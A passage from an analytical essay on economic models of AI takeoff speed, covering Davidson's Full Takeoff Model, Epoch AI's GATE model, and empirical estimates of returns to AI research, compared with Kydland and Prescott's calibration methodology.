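To see how uncertain the model's results are, Epoch AI ran it 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameters. Davidson gave each parameter a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, with each half spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. For the returns to software research, the three values are 0.8, 1.25 and 5, so a quarter of the draws fall below the threshold of 1 and another quarter above 2.5, the ImageNet figure before halving.

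The draws are correlated. If investment grows quickly in one part of AI, it usually grows quickly in the others, and a high training requirement tends to come with a wide gap. Davidson thinks he made these correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extremes.

Some combinations of parameters contradict what was already known about AI's abilities. Suppose a draw has a training requirement of 10^30 FLOP and a gap of 7 OOMs. AI able to do 20% of tasks would then need only 10^23 FLOP, but by 2022 the largest known training run had used about 3 × 10^24. Epoch therefore redrew any set of parameters that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. It kept the training requirement fixed while redrawing the rest, because Bio Anchors had already adjusted that number for the limits of current AI. Wide gaps failed this test more often, so the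 median gap fell from 4 OOMs to 3.3. This is a crude form of Bayesian updating, in which an observation rules out part of the prior.

The *Monte Carlo analysis* has a median takeoff of 2.9 years, with 10% of runs below 0.8 years and 10% above 12.5. These figures cover only the 89% of runs that reach full automation before 2100. The median is shorter than the best-guess result partly because the gap is smaller. The draws also allow AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case AI is already speeding up its own development when takeoff begins.

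Davidson gets his forecast by adjusting this distribution by eye for sudden jumps in capability and for delays in deploying AI, neither of which the model represents. His forecast has a median of 3 years and a range from 0.3 to 20 years.

Davidson also ranks the parameters by how much the result changes when one moves from its conservative to its aggressive value while the others stay fixed. The training requirement, which he borrowed from other work, matters most, followed by the effective FLOP gap, which he set by judgment. The next five are, in order, the penalty for adding researchers who get in each other's way, the returns to software research, how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, the bottleneck parameter in research, and how far extra thinking time can replace training. When Epoch AI reran the model with a median training requirement of about 10^31 instead of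 10^36, the median takeoff time fell to 1.7 years.

Epoch AI calls this sensitivity analysis "superficial", and the reviewer asked Davidson to test pairs of parameters as well. Some parameters need to be changed together, such as the penalty for adding researchers and the returns to research. Historical data determine only the product of these two, according to a footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report*, so anyone who lowers one must raise the other to match the record. Gregory and Smith's calibrator faced the same problem with persistence and risk aversion.

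### Comparison with Kydland and Prescott

Davidson draws on growth economics in the chapters on the gap, investment and automation, and does not cite Kydland and Prescott or their critics there. He uses "calibrate" to mean fitting an equation to historical data, which is closer to what Kydland and Prescott called estimation. His procedure is still close to their computational experiment, and he takes most of his parameters from outside the events he wants to explain.

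Davidson is more open about uncertainty than Kydland and Prescott were. He draws parameters from ranges, as Canova and Ortega described, which partly does what Hansen and Heckman wanted. But many of his ranges express his own beliefs instead of published estimates, and the spread of results doesn't account for doubt about the equations. The reviewer compares the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft.

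The thermometer in Kydland and Prescott's analogy has two marks that anyone can check. Davidson has a rough lower mark, the small share of tasks that AI could automate in 2023, and an upper mark at 10^36 FLOP, which nobody had observed. Kydland and Prescott also measured business cycles in the same kind of economy that supplied their averages. The Full Takeoff Model starts from an economy where people do nearly all cognitive work and runs until they no longer need to do any. It keeps ρ constant throughout, though nobody knows whether other tasks could substitute for those left at 90% automation as easily as for those left at 10%.

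The models also treat decisions differently. Kydland and Prescott's households adjust their investment when returns change. In Davidson's model, investment grows at fixed rates before and after the wake-up until it reaches a cap, and Davidson calls these assumptions "hacky". If competition eliminated the profits from AI, real investors would probably invest less, but the model's spending on chips would still double about every three years. Epoch AI's later GATE model replaces these rules with a planner who chooses how much to invest.

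## Testing the takeoff models and estimating their parameters

The reviewer who disputed Davidson's effective FLOP gap also complained of a "Lack of Validation". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer suggested starting the Full Takeoff Model in 2012 and checking how well it predicts the next ten years of AI progress. Another suggestion was to find the model's earliest surprising prediction, perhaps for around 2027, and wait to see whether it comes true.

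The 2012 test would be weaker than it sounds because, as the reviewer admits, Davidson probably fitted some parameters to the years it covers. He did estimate the returns to hardware research from graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. A fair test would use only what a modeller could have known in 2012. Even that would barely test the most important part of the model, the feedback from automation to research, because AI automated very little work between 2012 and 2022. A good result would mainly confirm that Davidson had extrapolated spending and efficiency correctly.

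Tests of this kind were still scarce two years after his report. Epoch AI's technical paper *GATE* (2025) lists comparisons of models' past performance among the things the economics of AI has too little of.

### A model with a planner

In GATE, Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, a planner chooses how much to invest. This brings GATE closer to Kydland and Prescott's economy, where households choose how much to consume and save, and both models build on the same growth theory. Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research, and divides computing power between training AI and running it. The planner aims to maximise the discounted well-being that a typical household gets from consumption. The computer starts with a guess at the whole plan and repeatedly adjusts it to raise well-being.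 In the default version, the planner knows in advance how much automation each investment will bring.

Epoch AI's launch post for the model, *GATE* (2025), says the default run immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the figure for 2025 at 24%, or $25 trillion. They consider the default run's 23% growth rate for 2027 "extremely unlikely" to be correct. The technical paper's starting figures for compute, hardware research and software research total about $300 billion a year, so the planner spends roughly 80 times as much as the world did.

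The planner spends this much because full automation would let AI do work that now earns people about $50 trillion a year worldwide. It can be worth spending trillions to bring that forward by a few years. Potlogea and Ho tried making the planner undervalue research, as firms do when others benefit from their discoveries, but initial investment barely changed. When they also made the planner unsure how much AI could automate, initial investment fell to 15% of output. They can't say which missing feature explains the rest of the gap between the model and actual investment, and they take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

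That reading is possible, because a planner does what is best for the household and real investors may do something else. But Kydland wanted a model to give roughly correct answers to questions whose answers we already know, and how much was invested in 2025 is one of those questions. GATE's growth forecast also depends on the investment that didn't happen. Market prices would allow more checks like this, since interest rates already reflect what investors expect. GATE has no markets and so produces no wages or interest rates, which is partly why *GATE* proposes a market version.

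### GATE's default values

Epoch AI sets the ordinary economic parameters much as Kydland and Prescott did. It bases the AI parameters on studies, earlier forecasts and judgement.

| Parameter | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | 0.35 | Published estimates, mostly between 0.2 and 0.6 |
| Discount rate | 5% a year | Rates of 3–7% in use in developed countries |
| Substitution between tasks, ρ | −0.65 | Studies of capital and labour in the US |
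| Returns to hardware research, before adjustment | 5.2 | Davidson's figure for graphics chips |
| Training requirement for full automation | 10^36.5 FLOP | Cotra's biological comparisons |
| Effective FLOP gap | about 6 OOMs | Compute trends and forecasts of automation |

The value of ρ illustrates Hansen and Heckman's concern. The underlying studies measured how easily American firms replace labour with capital, and found elasticities between 0.45 and 0.87. GATE instead uses ρ to describe how well more work on one task makes up for less work on another. Even if the estimates also apply to tasks, their range is wide. By the bottleneck formula in the previous section, automating half of all tasks could multiply their combined output by at most 3.5 at the low end and about 200 at the high end.

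Epoch AI defines the effective FLOP gap as 0.55 of the distance between the largest training run so far and the one needed for full automation. That distance is about 10.8 orders of magnitude, so the gap is about 6, compared with Davidson's 4. Epoch AI chose the fraction by combining the growth of training compute with predictions that AI could automate or affect a large share of work within a decade. One of those predictions was Davidson's, so agreement between the two models about takeoff would be only weak evidence for either.

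A few defaults are also unclear. The technical paper gives the limit on software efficiency as 10,000 times the 2025 level in a table but 100,000 times in the text. It also says there is "very limited empirical evidence" for many of the key parameters.

### Two reviews of GATE

Epoch AI published a review by the economist Ben Golub, who praised the model and recommended publication. His main criticism was that ρ stays fixed throughout the simulation. An AI system that takes over routine work may at first make experienced staff more valuable, then become good enough to supervise or replace them. It would then change from a complement to a substitute, which a constant ρ can't represent. For this reason, Golub thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might be fragile.

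Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected from the other direction in *Comments from Ryan*. He asked how GATE treats falling returns to software research, AI that becomes better at research as its training grows, and AI that speeds up the building of chip factories. As far as he could tell, its assumptions on these points amounted to ignoring superhuman AI, which he considered a fatal flaw. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median forecast. He had spent about three hours on the paper and skimmed parts of it, but Potlogea and Ho largely confirm his point about software. They say a software intelligence explosion isn't possible in the model, because GATE's whole economy would have to grow by more than 1,000% for software to improve by several orders of magnitude in a year.

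In the model's documentation, Epoch AI says that GATE's outputs are conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and are more useful for qualitative patterns than for exact numbers. Potlogea and Ho defend one such pattern, a large acceleration in growth, which persists when they make the planner undervalue research, add uncertainty and stop workers from changing tasks. World output still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. They left these features out of the default run because adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable might build the answer they wanted into the model. Kydland and Prescott objected to choosing parameters by fit for a similar reason.

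This answers people who think GATE's exact numbers are wrong, but it is a weaker answer to Golub, who was worried about the qualitative results. Potlogea and Ho report that lower values of ρ usually don't prevent the acceleration, but a low constant ρ isn't the same as one that changes during takeoff. They are also somewhat reassured that critics attack GATE from both sides. However, errors in opposite directions cancel only if they are about the same size, and nobody has measured either.

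### Estimating the returns to research

One of the most important parameters in both models is r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Davidson got it by dividing one growth rate by another. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated it statistically, using a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

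A is efficiency and I is research input. The parameter λ sets how much extra research speeds up progress, β sets how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises, and θ is a scaling constant. The returns to research are r = λ/β. Davidson's shortcut gives the same value of r only once A and I are both growing exponentially at steady rates.

Their best data come from Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers improve by testing small changes. They converted 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024 into computing saved, and used the number of tests per day as the research input. Maximum likelihood gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The shortcut gives 55% / 23%, or 2.4, which is almost three times as high and above 1, the threshold above which AI research could accelerate itself. The statistical estimate doesn't rule out an r above 1 either, because two standard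 errors above it is 1.13. The number of tests may also reflect available computing power more than human research effort.

For the US economy, the same approach gave an r of about 0.25. The researchers had 66 yearly observations, but research and productivity had risen together so smoothly that the data gave only about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent observations would. They couldn't reject the hypothesis that research had no effect on productivity.

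Erdil and colleagues had only one long-run measure of progress for each of four other kinds of software. They counted the people publishing on each subject and used Bayesian estimation, starting from a prior with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5.

| Field | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
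| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Only the logic solvers have a range entirely above 1. The ranges may also look more precise than they are, because the researchers used the shortcut to set the prior's time scale, a choice they call quite significant. Still, the results give Davidson's 1.25 some of the support it lacked when he simply halved the ImageNet figure, and his range of 0.8 to 5 covers most of the table.

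GATE also uses this study, but combines numbers from different fields. It takes λ = 0.4 from Stockfish and r = 1.25 as typical of software, which makes β 0.32, whereas the Stockfish data gave 0.48. It then multiplies λ by 0.35 to convert research effort into money, since doubling a budget doesn't double the effective number of researchers. The long-run return to money is therefore 0.14 / 0.32 = 0.44. With that return, a tenfold gain in software requires a research budget about 190 times larger, which helps explain why software progress can't far outpace economic growth in GATE.

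### Can researchers replace compute?

AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as people with ideas. If AI supplied millions of researchers but the number of chips stayed the same, progress would depend on how well extra thought could replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity of substitution.

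Whitfill and Wu's model has the same threshold as Davidson's if the elasticity is above 1, so software progress can accelerate without more chips when r is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed stock of chips limits research however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, and in Stockfish, improvements became harder to find.

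The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If researchers become more expensive relative to compute and a company responds by using much more compute per employee, researchers and compute are good substitutes. Regressing compute per employee on this relative price gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

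Their other specification assumes that useful experiments must be close in scale to the largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute, so cheaper chips don't necessarily buy more experiments. This specification gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. So the same 27 observations suggest that a software explosion is very unlikely under this specification but possible under the other.

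The second estimate is less informative than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no data on each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Because the second regression holds training compute constant, it also holds research compute constant, and the estimate reflects only how the number of employees changed with relative wages. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio of research compute to training compute changed.

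The first estimate also has problems. Companies bought more compute as it got cheaper, but they would have bought more anyway because larger models worked better, and the regression can wrongly count this increase as substitution. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but in their model an elasticity below 1 has the opposite implication from one above 1.

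The reviewer of Davidson's report had already agreed that software research should depend on experiments, but noted that small experiments can often predict how a new design will perform at large scale. Among more recent models, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds possible shortages of human labour, experimental compute and data to the feedback loop, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out shortages of experimental compute, citing Whitfill and Wu. The latter paper focuses on a distinction closer to Greenblatt's concern. Better technology can let the same chips do more AI research, or it can reduce the share of research tasks that only humans can do.

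These two kinds of progress have very different effects when tasks are poor substitutes. More AI work on tasks that AI already does soon stops raising output, because the tasks left to humans limit it. Reducing the share of tasks that humans do raises that limit. With Davidson's elasticity of two thirds, the bottleneck formula implies that cutting this share by 1% raises the maximum output by about 3%. A modeller therefore needs to know how much of each kind of progress to expect, which a single measure of software efficiency doesn't provide.

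### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Davidson's halved returns of 1.25, combined with research growing at 20% a year, imply that software efficiency grows by 25% a year and doubles in about three years. Later estimates are much higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, so efficiency doubles every four to five months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study.

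To estimate how fast algorithms improve, Ho and colleagues put 179 AI models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then estimated how much capability increases with compute from three families of Llama models, each family sharing one training recipe. They attributed any improvement not due to compute to better algorithms. The estimated gain was a factor of 4, 5 or 20 per year, depending on the family, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to a factor of 50.

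The definitions also differ. Davidson started from the compute needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, while Ho and colleagues cover many skills and include reasoning models, which spend more compute when answering. Some of their measured gain therefore comes from methods that an ImageNet comparison would miss. Even so, Davidson's rate of progress looks too low for the language models that followed his report. This doesn't show that r was too low, because research effort may also have grown much faster than 20% a year. If r is 1.25, a sixfold annual gain would need research input to grow about fourfold a year.

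The rate of software progress may depend on the amount of compute, and a takeoff model that multiplies compute by one software number would miss this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with a gain that could be only twentyfold for a model trained with 10^16 FLOP. Most of the progress at large scale came from replacing an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. The reviewer had warned Davidson about this effect, calculating from published results for the two designs that a similar advance could be worth about 150 times more at 10^36 FLOP than at 10^24.

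In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well 13 of the company's models, before any further training, predicted unseen text from OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined these figures in an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Prediction error fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster.

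Davidson's model predicts an acceleration once AI starts to automate research, but other things can cause one. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. We can't distinguish between these explanations without figures for the compute and research effort behind each model. Data from other companies would help too, since a backlog at OpenAI wouldn't speed up its competitors.

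Prediction error also misses part of AI progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that prediction error doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same prediction error but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Prediction error can also change when capability scores don't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found no matching break in two capability indices in 2026, and suggested that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

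Capability indices give noisy evidence of acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed from April 2024, several months before the rise of reasoning models. But when they tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of the time.

The most direct evidence on the feedback loop would be the share of AI research that AI already does. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. In Davidson's simplified model, AI that does 25% of research tasks adds about as much to the growth of research as rising human investment does. But the two percentages aren't equivalent. Anthropic relied on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work Claude led, whereas automated tasks in Davidson's model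 take no human time. To compare the percentages, one would need to know how many hours the researchers saved and whether they moved to work Claude couldn't do.
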